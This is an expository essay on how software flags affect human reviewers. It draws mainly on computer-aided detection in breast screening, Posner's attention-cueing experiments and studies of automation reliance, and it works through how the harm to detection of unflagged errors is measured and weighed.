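# Automated flags and the errors they leave unflagged

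## What flags do in a review, and how their effect is counted

In breast screening, a trained reader, usually a radiologist, examines X-ray images of the breasts (mammograms) and decides whether to call the woman back for further tests. Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks possible abnormalities on these images for the reader to check. Suppose the software circles an area of overlapping normal tissue but leaves a small tumour elsewhere on the mammogram unmarked. The reader rightly dismisses the circled area and may or may not then find the tumour. If the reader misses it but would have found it on an unmarked image, the circle did harm.

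Marks in the wrong place are common. Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008), in *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, ran CAD on mammograms from two British screening centres. They had full data on 312 women who had breast cancer at the time or developed it later. The software marked the mammograms of 204 of these women, but it marked the tumour site in only 119 and placed every mark elsewhere in the other 85.

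Many kinds of review use software to direct people's attention to possible problems. Spelling checkers underline words, hospital systems raise alerts about prescriptions, and code analysers highlight suspicious lines. In breast screening, the software is now often sold as AI, and *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers 12 German sites that used one such system between 2021 and 2023. Flags usually help people find the flagged problems. In some experiments, though, people also found fewer of the unflagged problems than they did without the software. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?*, describe the general case, in which an operator fails to react to a dangerous situation because the computer raised no alarm.

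### Terms

A flag is any mark, highlight, prompt or alert by which software directs a reviewer to an item. Most flags point to a place, but some apply to a whole case. For example, in *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) tested a system that displayed "Cancer Present" beside the mammogram without marking the image. The flagger is the software that decides which items get a flag. A false flag is a flag on an item with nothing wrong with it.

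An unflagged error is a real problem that carries no flag, whether or not there are flags elsewhere in the material. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, distinguish two kinds of unflagged cancer. They call a cancer "unmarked" if the software put nothing on the mammogram, and "incorrectly marked" if all the software's marks lie away from the tumour.

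Sensitivity is the share of real problems that a person, a flagger or the two together detect. Specificity is the share of problem-free cases that they correctly pass. Developers can raise one while lowering the other by moving the threshold at which the software raises a flag. Gilbert and colleagues set their threshold to catch about 85% of masses and 98% of calcifications (small calcium deposits that can be an early sign of cancer), which produced about 2.5 false marks per woman. About 64% of the cancer-free mammograms in their sample carried at least one flag, so the flagger's specificity, counted by mammogram, was 36%. The human readers called back 5% of the same cancer-free women, a specificity of 95%.

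A sensitivity figure means little unless the reader knows which problems were counted. In one study, software marked 94% of the tumours that radiologists had found at the original screening, but 38% of all the tumours, including those found later.

Prevalence is the share of reviewed cases that contain a problem. In breast screening it is under 1%. Among 10,000 women, fewer than 100 have cancer, and if the software flags 64% of the others, the reader sees more than 6,300 mammograms with only false flags. Most experiments use a far higher prevalence, because otherwise they would need an enormous number of cases to include enough cancers. It was 10% in Patterson and Kunar's experiments and 33% in the trial that Alberdi and colleagues analysed. In its guidance on testing CAD, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts such enriched samples but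 warns that they will probably change how readers perform.

### Three ways an error goes unflagged

Sometimes the flagger looks for the right kind of error but misses one, as when a program for finding masses fails to flag a faint mass. A better algorithm or a lower threshold would catch more of these, though the lower threshold would also produce more false flags.

Some flaggers are not designed to look for certain kinds of error. In separate guidance for manufacturers, the FDA notes that a CAD device may be built to detect a single type of abnormality, and says training should cover a device's known limits, such as not identifying calcified nodules. A device with that limit could find everything it is meant to find and still leave every calcified nodule unflagged. Its sensitivity figure would not show this, because sensitivity is measured only on what the device is meant to find.

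Some errors are omissions, such as a termination clause missing from a contract or a medicine the patient needs missing from a list. An omission leaves no word or line to mark, so software can report it only if it has a list of what should be there, and most flaggers that scan the material have no such list. We can learn little about omissions from mammography, because a tumour is always something present in the breast.

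The FDA's model warning for CAD labels would in principle cover all of these. It tells users not to rely solely on the marks and to review the entire set of images. Only testing can show whether people are able to follow that advice.

### Why a low detection rate proves nothing alone

The readers in Gilbert and colleagues' study called back 82% of the women whose tumour was flagged and 15% of those whose tumour was not. The flags may not be the cause of that gap.

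But the two groups of tumours were very different. Radiologists had already found 80 of the 119 flagged tumours at the original screening in 1996, compared with 5 of the 193 unflagged ones. Doctors diagnosed the other 188 unflagged tumours later, many of them years later. The study also counted a flag as correctly placed only if the old mammogram showed at least minimal signs of cancer at that spot. The unflagged group therefore included every tumour that was invisible in 1996, which no reader could have found.

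Gilbert and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite, that the absence of a correct flag had not misled readers, because readers called back 29 of the 193 women whose tumour had no flag on it. The figures can't show that either, because nobody had the same readers read the mammograms without the software. They might have called back 29 of these women that way, or perhaps 50.

The trial that Alberdi and colleagues analysed includes the missing comparison, because its 50 readers each read 180 mammograms, 60 of them from women with cancer, once with flags and once without. The researchers knew which tumours the software marked, so they could sort the readers' misses by that even in the sessions without flags. In those sessions the readers missed 14% of the cancers that the software marks correctly and 57% of those it gets wrong, a gap of 43 percentage points. The tumours that are hard for the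 software are mostly hard for people too. With flags the gap was 47 points, and someone who had only that number might have attributed all of it to the flags.

To measure how flags affect a review, researchers have to compare detection of the same errors with and without flags. The baseline detection rate is the share of a set of errors that reviewers find when they see no flags. The drop in detection of unflagged errors is the baseline rate for those errors minus the rate at which reviewers find them when flags appear elsewhere. Researchers measure this drop by running the flagger on all the material, recording what it leaves unflagged, and then hiding the flags from some reviewers or in some sessions. The FDA recommends using the same cases in both conditions, or at least cases from the same population. If the same people read everything twice, it recommends at least four weeks between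 readings so that they do not remember the cases. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, a recent test of AI support, left six weeks between readings.

A good flagger leaves few unflagged errors to study. Alberdi and colleagues found too few in the original trial for firm estimates, so they assembled a new test set in which the software had missed 20 of the 30 cancers. The FDA advises manufacturers against choosing test cases by the device's own performance. Both positions are reasonable, because a set with many misses gives a better measurement of how much flags harm the detection of unflagged errors, but the average effect over that set doesn't indicate the average in practice, where the software misses a much smaller share of errors.

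What counts as finding an error also matters. Most mammography studies give a reader credit for calling back a woman with cancer, whatever the reason. In the handbook chapter *Computer Aided Detection*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues checked the readers' written reports from the trial and found that about 13.5% of the call-backs of women with cancer were for a spot that was not the cancer. A false flag could therefore prompt a call-back that is scored as correct. Scoring by location avoids this problem but takes much more work.

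### The accounting

Weighting these separate measurements gives the overall effect of the flags. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) treats the reader and the software as one system, and the later handbook chapter applies this idea to groups of cases. The overall effect is the sum of the flags' effects on each group, each multiplied by how common the group is. The simplest version has two groups, flagged and unflagged errors.

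Let s be the flagger's sensitivity, so that it flags a share s of all errors and leaves 1 − s unflagged. Let b be the baseline detection rate and h the detection rate with flags shown, and let F and U stand for flagged and unflagged errors. Without flags, reviewers find a share s·bF + (1 − s)·bU of all errors. With flags they find s·hF + (1 − s)·hU. Subtracting the one from the other gives

change in detection = s(hF − bF) − (1 − s)(bU − hU)

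The formula takes the gain on flagged errors and subtracts the loss on unflagged errors, scaled by how many unflagged errors there are.

In an invented example, a flagger catches 80 of 100 errors. With flags, reviewers detect 90% of the flagged errors, up from 70%, but only 30% of the unflagged ones, down from 50%.

| | Errors | Found without flags | Found with flags | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
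| Flagged | 80 | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Unflagged | 20 | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| All | 100 | 66 | 78 | +12 |

Both rates moved by 20 points, but the flagged errors are four times as numerous, so the reviewers come out 12 errors ahead.

That verdict assumes that all errors matter equally. Suppose each unflagged error does five times the harm of a flagged one, which could happen if the developers built the flagger around common mistakes and the rare ones do most of the damage. The flags still prevent 16 units of harm, but the loss is now 4 × 5 = 20 units, so they increase total harm by 4 units. In this example, the flags break even when an unflagged error does four times the harm of a flagged one.

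A better flagger can make the flags worth having again. If s rises to 0.9 and the detection rates do not change, the gain becomes 18 and the loss 2, or 10 after weighting by harm. But the rates might change. Reviewers may rely more on a flagger that is nearly always right, which would lower hU. The errors it still misses may also be ones that people seldom find anyway, which would lower bU and reduce the possible loss. The loss can never exceed (1 − s)·bU, because it counts only errors that reviewers would have found without flags.

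Early estimates of CAD's potential benefit in effect left out the cancers that flags could cause readers to miss. Alberdi and colleagues illustrate such an estimate with the trial's figures. Readers without flags missed 24.7% of cancers. If flags led them to catch every correctly marked cancer, and they lost nothing elsewhere, the miss rate would drop to 14.3%, a gain of about 10.5 points. A similar earlier calculation by Warren Burhenne and colleagues put the potential gain for another set of cancers at 16 points, and according to the handbook chapter their work helped support the FDA's approval of CAD. The potential loss can be calculated the same way. The software got about a quarter of the trial's cancers wrong, and unaided readers found 43% of those, so the maximum loss was about 10.7 points, roughly equal to the maximum gain. The trial found no significant overall change in sensitivity,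 which is compatible with flags having no effect or helping and hurting equally. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, warn that common assessment methods can miss this sort of harm.

The formula covers detection only. False flags can also lead reviewers to raise alarms about cases with no problem, and they take time to check. A full account would quantify both effects. In breast screening, Alberdi and colleagues rank a missed cancer as a more severe failure than a false alarm, but note that needless call-backs and biopsies harm healthy women.

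### When the reviewer sees the flags

All four detection rates can depend on the point in the review at which the flags appear. There are three common arrangements.

The FDA calls a review concurrent reading when flags are shown from the start or are available at any time during the review. In the AI study with the six-week gap, radiologists had a score for the whole examination and the location and score of each suspicious finding. A spelling checker that underlines words as the writer types works the same way.

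Flags can instead appear after a first look without them. This was the usual procedure for CAD in mammography, and Gilbert and colleagues followed it. The reader examined the films and wrote down any abnormalities before opening the marks and rechecking the films against them. This makes a study cheaper to run, because the first look can serve as the baseline for the second within a single session, and the FDA accepts designs of this type. But the baseline may be too low, because readers who know that flags are coming may be readier to let a doubtful case go at first, a possibility that Alberdi and colleagues raise in their chapter. Part of the harm from flags would then already be in the baseline, and the study would understate it. Measuring the baseline in a separate session, where readers expect no flags, avoids this.

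Finally, flags can stay hidden until the reviewer asks for them. In the interactive system tested in *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography* (2013), the reader queries a spot on the image and the software shows its finding for that spot, if it has one. No marks elsewhere on the image distract the reader. This display can help a reader judge a suspicious area, but it can't help them find a tumour they have overlooked, because they won't query that spot.

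## What attention experiments show about valid and invalid cues

An arrow that points left just before a light comes on at the right is the simplest misplaced flag. Michael Posner, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, began timing people's responses to cues of this kind in the 1970s, using a method now called the Posner cueing task. Each trial takes a couple of seconds and leaves out nearly everything that makes a real review difficult, but this simplicity lets researchers measure the effect of a single cue to within a few milliseconds.

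### One trial, step by step

Posner, Snyder and Davidson (1980), in *Attention and the Detection of Signals*, describe several versions of the task. In one of them, 12 volunteers went through trials like this:

1. The volunteer looks at the centre of a screen and tries to keep their eyes there (fixation).
2. A cue appears at the centre. It is either an arrow pointing left or right, or a plus sign.
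3. About a second later, a capital letter (the target) appears to the left or right of centre, a bit less than a fist's width away at arm's length.
4. The volunteer presses a key as fast as possible. The key is the same whatever the letter and whichever the side.

No letter appeared on about a quarter of trials, which discouraged people from pressing the key on a guess. When a letter followed an arrow, it appeared on the side the arrow pointed to 80% of the time (valid trials) and on the other side 20% of the time (invalid trials). Trials with a plus sign were neutral, because the letter was equally likely to appear on either side.

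Responses took an average of 249 milliseconds on valid trials, 266 on neutral trials and 297 on invalid trials. Eye movements do not explain the differences. Posner's group monitored people's eyes in an earlier experiment with the same kind of cue and found movements of more than one degree on fewer than 4% of trials. Those trials did not alter the result. People can evidently shift attention to a place without looking at it.

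### Benefit, cost and the neutral cue

Compared with the neutral time of 266 milliseconds, responses were 17 milliseconds faster after a valid cue (249) and 31 milliseconds slower after an invalid cue (297). According to the review *Visual attention*, the task is named after Posner because he and his colleagues saw that a neutral baseline would let them measure the two effects separately.

A valid trial roughly corresponds to a flagged error in a review, an invalid trial to an unflagged error with a false flag elsewhere, and a neutral trial to a review without flags. Cue validity, the probability that the target is where the cue points, covers only trials that have a target. Its nearest counterpart is therefore the flagger's sensitivity, which does not measure how many flags are false.

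The calculation for flags also applies here, with milliseconds in place of detection rates. At 80% validity, the arrows save 0.8 × 17 milliseconds and lose 0.2 × 31, a net gain of about 7 milliseconds per target. If the 17 and 31 millisecond effects stayed the same at other validities, the arrows would save time on average whenever they were right more than about 65% of the time.

But the split between benefit and cost depends on the choice of neutral cue. Jonides and Mack argued in 1984 that a neutral cue should match the informative cues in everything except the information. A plus sign may be quicker or slower to interpret than an arrow, or may leave people less ready to respond. Posner and colleagues noticed such a mismatch in their own data, where people pressed the key too early more often after arrows than after plus signs. If arrows made people readier in general, the plus-sign trials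 were too slow a baseline. If a better-matched cue had made neutral responses 10 milliseconds faster, the benefit would have been 7 milliseconds and the cost 41, even though people responded to the arrows exactly as before.

The sum of the two, 48 milliseconds, does not depend on the neutral cue, which is why Posner and colleagues relied on it. Other researchers have tried different neutral cues. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, for example, used an arrow with a head at each end, which at least looks like the informative cue. The sum isn't enough to determine whether flags are worse than no flags, because it would be the same if invalid cues did no harm and valid ones gave a benefit of 48 milliseconds.

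An expectation can also slow responses to unexpected events without speeding responses to expected ones. Posner and colleagues had six volunteers respond to four lights, one of which was the likeliest to come on (79%, against 7% for each of the others). In some blocks of trials, a digit before each trial named the likeliest light. In others, the volunteers learned which light it was only once, at the start of the block. The digit sped up responses to the likeliest light and slowed responses to the others, while learning it once only slowed responses to the others. A repeat with 12 more people gave the same result. Posner and colleagues suggest that people stop holding their attention at the expected place unless something prompts them each time. That would explain why responses to the likeliest light were no faster, but they said they did not know why the speeding was more fragile than the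 slowing.

### Arrows and flashes

An arrow at the centre of the screen is what psychologists call an endogenous cue, because people have to understand it and choose to follow it. Something that suddenly appears or brightens at the edge of vision is an exogenous cue, which draws attention there directly. A highlight that pops up over a line of text is partly both, since it appears suddenly and the reader also knows what it means.

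Posner's best-known paper on the task, *Orienting of Attention* (1980), used flashes as cues. Posner (2014), a retrospective also titled *Orienting of attention*, describes the set-up. There was a box on either side of the centre, one box briefly changed in brightness as the cue, and the target was an asterisk. When the target appeared at the brightened box 80% of the time, people responded faster there within the first 200 milliseconds, and the advantage lasted. In another condition, the target appeared there only 20% of the time and elsewhere 80%. People who knew this should have ignored the flash or used it as a signal to attend elsewhere, but they were still faster at the brightened box for the first 200 milliseconds. After that, the advantage moved to the likelier place.

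A flash can affect people's performance even when it carries no information about where a target will appear. In *Modulation of attention networks serving reorientation in healthy aging*, a green bar appeared on one side of the screen, and the target followed on that side half the time. The 92 adults in the analysis were still faster and more accurate when the target appeared on the same side as the bar.

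Flashes also tend to have stronger effects than arrows. Juola, Koshino and Warner (1995) summarise earlier findings that flashes act sooner, that at their peak they help more when valid and hinder more when invalid, and that people find it harder to move their attention away from them. However, Posner, Cohen and Rafal found in *Neural Systems Control of Spatial Orienting* that a flash first helps detection at its location and later hinders it.

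### Does attention improve what people see?

Posner and colleagues compared attention to a spotlight that makes detection more efficient inside its beam. On this view, attention is limited, so directing it to the cued location leaves less for other locations.

Alternatively, people may take in both places equally well but demand less evidence at the cued place before they respond. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment of such decisions, calls the amount of evidence demanded the criterion. Lowering the criterion where the target is likely and raising it where the target is unlikely would produce a cueing effect even if perception were the same at both places.

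Posner and colleagues had several arguments against this. In the experiment with letters, some cues also hinted at which letter would appear, but the hint made almost no difference to how fast people responded. They reasoned that if any useful information helped people separate signal from background, the hint should have helped too. This is a weak test on its own, because people didn't need to know the letter to press the key.

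A second experiment tested whether people respond faster at the cued place simply because they demand less evidence there, in which case they should also make more mistakes there. Eight volunteers pushed a switch up or down depending on whether a square of light appeared above or below a line. They were faster at the cued place and slower at the uncued one, with no significant difference in error rates.

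The spotlight idea also implies that people cannot prepare for two separate places at once. To test this, Posner and colleagues used a row of four lights, one with a 65% chance of coming on, another with 25% and the remaining two with 5% each. When the 25% light was next to the 65% light, people responded to it almost as fast. When another light stood between them, people responded to the 25% light about as slowly as to the 5% lights. If people were only adjusting their criterion to the odds, the distance between the two lights should not have mattered.

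### The ideal observer

Eckstein, Shimozaki and Abbey (2002), in *The footprints of visual attention in the Posner cueing paradigm*, revived the less dramatic explanation and made it more exact. They asked what a perfect decision-maker would do if it saw both places equally well and had no limit on its attention. This ideal observer still detects more targets at the cued place, because it weights the evidence from each place by the probability that the target is there.

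Suppose that a target is present on half of all trials, in one of two places, and that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. The evidence at each place can be expressed as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that evidence would be with a target there than without one. A ratio of 4 favours a target and a ratio of 0.1 counts strongly against one. With a cue validity of v, the observer calculates

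combined ratio = v × (ratio at the cued place) + (1 − v) × (ratio at the uncued place)

and answers "present" if the result is above 1.

Suppose the target produces a ratio of 4 at either place, while the empty place gives 0.1. At 80% validity, a target at the cued place yields 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 3.22, so the observer reports it. The same target at the uncued place yields 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 4 = 0.88, so the observer misses it. With an uninformative cue (50% validity), the result is 2.05 in both cases, so the observer reports the target at either place.

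The same formula gives the strength of evidence that a target needs at each place if the other place again gives 0.1:

| Cue validity | Ratio needed at the cued place | Ratio needed at the uncued place |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| 95% | 1.05 | 18.1 |
| 100% | 1.0 | No ratio is enough |

As the cue becomes more reliable, the observer needs slightly less evidence to report a target at the cued place and much more at the uncued place. It therefore misses a larger share of the targets at the uncued place, but this weighting finds the most targets overall for a given rate of false alarms. A reviewer who behaved this way would miss a larger share of the unflagged errors as the flagger improved, though there would be fewer of these errors.

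Weighting each place by the probability that the target will appear there is the best policy only if all misses are equally bad. If missing a target at the uncued place did five times the harm, the observer should multiply that place's weight by five. At 80% validity, the weights would then be 0.8 for the cued place and 1.0 for the uncued one, so the observer would slightly favor the uncued place.

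### How people compare with it

Eckstein and colleagues tested four people on 12,500 trials each. A square appeared for 150 milliseconds as a cue around one of two places, then two blurry blobs appeared in visual noise for 50 milliseconds. On half the trials one blob had extra contrast, and on 80% of those trials that blob was at the cued place. The participants had to say whether the extra contrast was present.

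Participants detected 82% to 89% of targets at the cued place and 65% to 73% at the uncued place. The gap for individual participants ranged from 11 to 23 percentage points, close to what the ideal observer predicts. The experiment had no neutral trials, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from the cue improving detection at the cued place and how much came from it worsening detection at the uncued place.

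The researchers collected the trials on which someone reported a target that wasn't there. Something in the random noise must have looked like a target on those trials, so averaging the noise shows what each person was looking for. The patterns had about the same shape at both places but were stronger at the cued one. People therefore looked for the same thing in both places and gave more weight to what they found at the cued place. The estimated weights for the cued place were 0.76, 0.80, 0.84 and 0.88, against an ideal of 0.8. The small differences in shape would have produced gaps of between −4 and +2 points, far too little to explain the results.

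Eckstein and colleagues also considered a person who attends to only one place per trial, the cued one 80% of the time. Such a person would show a gap of about 45 points, nearly twice the largest gap they observed. So the participants did not attend only to the cued place and ignore the rest.

But the ideal observer can't explain everything. It gives equal weight to both places when a cue is uninformative, so it predicts no effect from the green bar that was right half the time. Eckstein and colleagues list uninformative cues among the results their model does not cover, along with more complex tasks in which attention does seem to improve processing. Posner's retrospective describes an experiment by Marisa Carrasco in which attending to the centre of vision made people worse at a task that required coarser vision than they have there. An observer that only reweighted evidence to improve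 its answers would not get worse. Recordings of electrical brain activity also show stronger early responses to things at attended places.

Researchers also disagree about whether an uninformative flash changes what people see. Kerzel, Zarian and Souto (2009) argue that the flash acts after perception, because its effects on accuracy are hard to find in conditions where voluntary attention has robust effects. The higher accuracy in the green-bar study does not refute this argument. The target in that study stayed on the screen for 2.5 seconds, so mistakes may have come more from pressing the wrong key than from failing to see the target.

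The evidence therefore supports both mechanisms, although weighting alone can explain the results of the simple task that Eckstein and colleagues used. The difference matters for flags because a reviewer who gives unflagged places too little weight might correct this after learning how often the flagger misses errors, or how serious the missed errors are. That knowledge would help less if a flag draws attention automatically or uses up a limited supply of it.

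### Does the cost grow with validity?

Under the ideal observer model, a cue's effect should depend on its validity, but Posner's comparison of flashes at 80% and 20% validity supports this only for the later part of the response. In the first 200 milliseconds, the flash helped people at its own location at both validities. Once they had time to use the odds, their advantage moved to wherever the target was more likely to appear.

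In the experiment with four lights, people responded to a light with a 25% chance of coming on either nearly as fast as to the most likely light or nearly as slowly as to the 5% lights, depending on where it was. How much responses slow at a given place therefore depends on its distance from the cue as well as on the odds. We can't tell from these experiments how many more errors a reviewer would miss if a flagger's sensitivity rose from, say, 80% to 95%.

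### From milliseconds to reviews

A delay of 31 milliseconds would not matter to someone who spends a minute on a mammogram or an hour on a contract. Reviewers can also move their eyes and go back over the material, which people in these experiments could not do. The targets that participants missed in the experiment by Eckstein and colleagues were faint, appeared for a twentieth of a second, and were then covered by stronger noise. With more time, participants might have found many of them.

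The task probably makes recovering from an invalid cue easier than it is in a real review. Posner's targets appeared suddenly on a nearly empty screen, and a sudden appearance draws attention by itself, even after an invalid cue. A tumour or a wrong dose is there from the start. Posner's retrospective describes change blindness experiments in which people failed to report large changes to a picture, including the replacement of a diner's head with a horse's, when no flicker or movement signalled the change. A reviewer who is attending to a false flag may likewise have no signal to draw their attention to the real problem.

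The benefits of cues may also be larger in reviews. Posner and colleagues expected location cues to help most in cluttered scenes, where the cues show people which of many things to examine. *The footprints of visual attention during search* reports that search typically improves when cues indicate the target's possible locations, often by about as much as it would for an ideal or nearly ideal observer.

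The number of targets also differs. These tasks have at most one target per trial, so evidence for a target at the cued place is also evidence that the other place is empty. That is why the weights in the formula add up to 1. A contract can have a flagged error in one clause and an unflagged error in another, and finding the flagged one is no reason to think the rest is sound. Reviewers may still struggle to find both. Posner cites work by John Duncan in which people became much worse at detecting a second target after they had detected one.

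Targets are also far more common in the laboratory than in breast screening. In Posner's experiment with letters, a target appeared on about three-quarters of trials, so an arrow pointed to one about 60% of the time. People in the cueing task therefore have good reason to follow the arrow. In breast screening, cancer is rare and the software often marks healthy tissue, so nearly every mark is false. A mammogram reader soon learns that most marks are false, but also that a cancer, if present, is more likely to be at a mark than at any other single spot.

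One of Posner and colleagues' pilot studies bears directly on false flags. Volunteers had to press a key if a digit appeared and do nothing if a letter appeared. When a letter appeared at the cued place, they often pressed the key anyway, and they found it frustrating to hold back. Once they had a separate key for letters, they made errors at the same rate at every place and still responded faster at the cued one. Requiring a decision either way removed the false alarms and kept the benefit of the cue, at least when the choice was between a letter and a digit.

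## Why people may miss more where there is no flag

When flags lead a reviewer to miss an unflagged error, the reviewer may never have looked at it, or may have looked and decided that nothing was wrong. Researchers have proposed explanations for both cases.

A flag may draw the reviewer's attention away from the rest of the material, as a misplaced arrow does in the cueing task. Someone who has found one problem may stop searching too soon, which radiologists call satisfaction of search. Or people may search less carefully throughout because they expect the software to catch most problems. In all these cases, we would expect the reviewer to have barely glanced at the error, or not to have looked at it at all. But a reviewer may also look at the error, find it suspicious, and then dismiss it because they take the missing flag as a sign that it is harmless.

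The explanations also differ in where detection should get worse:

| Explanation | Did the reviewer look at the error? | Where detection should drop |
|---|---|---|
| Attention drawn to flags | Usually not | Material with a flag elsewhere |
| Search stopped after a find | Usually not | Material in which the reviewer has already found a problem |
| Reduced vigilance | Often not | Everywhere, including material with no flags |
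| Missing flag read as an all-clear | Yes | Anything without a flag, mainly doubtful cases |

If readers miss more tumours on mammograms with no marks, a mark on the same image cannot have distracted them. A reviewer who dismisses a false flag has not found anything, so that flag should not end the search early.

Flags can also do harm when nobody trusts them. Alberdi and colleagues note in their 2009 review that radiologists want to work out why each mark is there. That takes time and effort, and a large number of false flags may leave a reviewer too rushed or overloaded to finish the search.

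### Looking at an error without recognising it

Recording eye movements may not be enough to test these explanations, because a reviewer can look straight at a problem and not recognise it. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, describe three kinds of miss: the person never looks at the target, looks too briefly to recognise it, or looks long enough but rejects it. In one study of chest X-rays, radiologists had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. In simpler laboratory searches for letters, people had looked at only about half of the second targets they missed.

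Researchers usually use a time limit to separate brief looks from rejections, but some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. When one group instead asked radiologists to talk aloud as they read, fewer of the misses appeared to be deliberate rejections. Talking aloud also reduced the number of misses, so the method changed the behaviour it was meant to measure.

If a reader recorded a suspicious spot before seeing the flags and withdrew it after finding no flag there, that would be better evidence for the all-clear explanation. But a reader who initially passes over a doubtful case because they know flags are coming leaves no such record.

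In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) found indirect evidence from the British trial of 50 readers that the absence of flags can reassure people. Readers who had been unsure about a cancer-free mammogram without the computer aid tended to be closer to the right decision with it. The researchers suggest that the lack of marks reassured them. They found no similar shift for cancers. However, experts often change their minds on a second reading, and the researchers could not rule out chance variation.

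### Stopping after a find

Radiologists described satisfaction of search in the 1960s, but researchers still disagree about its cause. Finding one target may make people stop early, prepare them to look for similar targets, or take up attention and memory they need to find another. Adamo and colleagues found some support for all three ideas. In early tests, radiologists spent as long on X-rays with two abnormalities as on those with one, which was evidence against early stopping. In other experiments, people missed fewer second targets when the first disappeared after they found it, which suggests that a found target keeps using memory.

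More recent evidence favours early stopping, at least in one task. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests. Each photograph had versions with an easy face, a hard face, or both. The 60 volunteers found the hard face 58.3% of the time when it was alone and 48.1% when the easy face was also there. Eighteen radiologists found it 68.5% of the time when it was alone and 50.0% when it wasn't.

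When the volunteers missed a hard face, they had searched for an average of 16.5 seconds if it was alone and 12.8 seconds in total if they had already found the easy face. People who kept searching longer after finding an easy face tended to show a smaller drop in detection. This was a correlation between people, so it does not prove that making someone search longer would remove the drop.

A correct flag could cause satisfaction of search by helping the reviewer find one problem quickly, but the evidence is thin. Adamo and colleagues cite a study in which CAD marks did not change how many second abnormalities radiologists missed. Injected dyes that make some abnormalities stand out did increase such misses, and the researchers who tested them suspected that the bright areas drew attention away from the rest of the image.

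### Complacency or choice

Psychologists often call reduced vigilance "complacency." *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* treats complacency and automation bias (the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own checking) as overlapping, with attention central to both.

In experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues, which Alberdi and colleagues summarise, students monitored simulated aircraft instruments with an automated aid. The researchers told them the aid could be wrong but the other instruments were completely reliable. Many still followed the aid when the instruments contradicted it, and they missed events it failed to report. Skitka's group attributed this to complacency.

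Neville Moray objected that the word "complacency" blames operators for problems that often lie in the automation. Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon argued that people may know an aid is unreliable and still depend on it to save effort for other work. Eye movements alone can't distinguish carelessness from a deliberate choice to save time, because both may leave the same places unchecked. But someone who is saving time should check more when time is plentiful or a miss would be more serious.

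### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer, an engineering psychologist, distinguishes compliance with a warning system, which means acting when it gives a warning, from reliance on it, which means not acting because it gives none. A reviewer who accepts a false flag has complied too readily, while one who lets an error through because it has no flag has relied too heavily.

The distinction came out of an experiment that Meyer (2001) reported in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*. Students ran a simulated production process and used a visual display to decide whether to produce. A red or green light gave them a second cue. Meyer varied how accurate the light was and how close it was to the display. The students partly adjusted to its accuracy, but they kept responding to a light that carried no information throughout the experiment. They found it particularly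 hard to ignore when it was integrated with the display. Many flags appear directly on the material under review, so reviewers may find useless ones hard to ignore too.

Meyer developed the distinction further in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. Compliance should depend on how often a warning is correct, and reliance on how often the absence of a warning is correct. But people do not fully separate the two, so false alarms may also affect reliance, and misses may also affect compliance.

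Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students track a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge went out of range on 40 of the 80 trials. Some students had no alarm and others had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught every out-of-range reading but gave 32 false alarms, and a fourth group's alarm missed 32 out-of-range readings. The researchers told students which kind of mistake to expect.

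The students with many false alarms could safely have ignored the gauge while the alarm was silent, because their alarm never missed a failure. Yet even during these silences they tracked the target less well than students with the perfect alarm, apparently because they kept checking the gauge. False alarms had reduced their reliance as well as their compliance. Students whose alarm often missed failures caught about 95% of the ones it missed. People can evidently compensate for a flagger's misses when they know about them and the misses are common, but a reviewer whose flagger seldom misses anything gets much less practice.

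### What a missing flag is worth

How much should a missing flag reassure a reviewer? Suppose that 5% of the steps in a long procedure are bad, and that the flagger catches 80% of these and falsely flags 10% of the good steps. Among 1,000 steps:

| | Bad | Good | Total | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 | 29.6% |
| Unflagged | 10 | 855 | 865 | 1.2% |
| All | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 5.0% |

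Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result without the table:

P(bad, given no flag) = (0.05 × 0.20) / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.90) = 1.2%

The risk that an unflagged step is bad is therefore less than a quarter of what it was before the flag result was known. A flagged step is about 26 times as likely to be bad as an unflagged one.

When software flags most of the material, a missing flag can be more informative than a flag. Suppose that software puts at least one mark on 90% of mammograms with cancer and on 64% of those without. A mark then multiplies the odds of cancer by only 1.4 (0.90/0.64), while the absence of marks divides them by 3.6 (0.36/0.10). Alberdi and colleagues (2004) made a similar point about computer-aided detection. Readers who learn to give marks little weight might still find an unmarked mammogram reassuring.

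Unflagged items can include many of the problems even when each one is very unlikely to have a problem. *Opportunistic Screening of Wolff-Parkinson-White Syndrome using Single-Lead AI-ECG Mobile System* (2025) describes software that checked heart recordings for a rare electrical fault. Cardiologists confirmed the fault in 25 of the 1,984 flagged recordings they reviewed (1.26%) and in 30 of the 46,120 unflagged ones (0.065%). The flagged recordings were about 19 times as likely to show the fault, but more than half of the confirmed cases had no flag. The cardiologists saw recordings that people had chosen to submit, often because the software had found some other abnormality, so these rates may not hold for all users.

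### The case for searching unflagged items less

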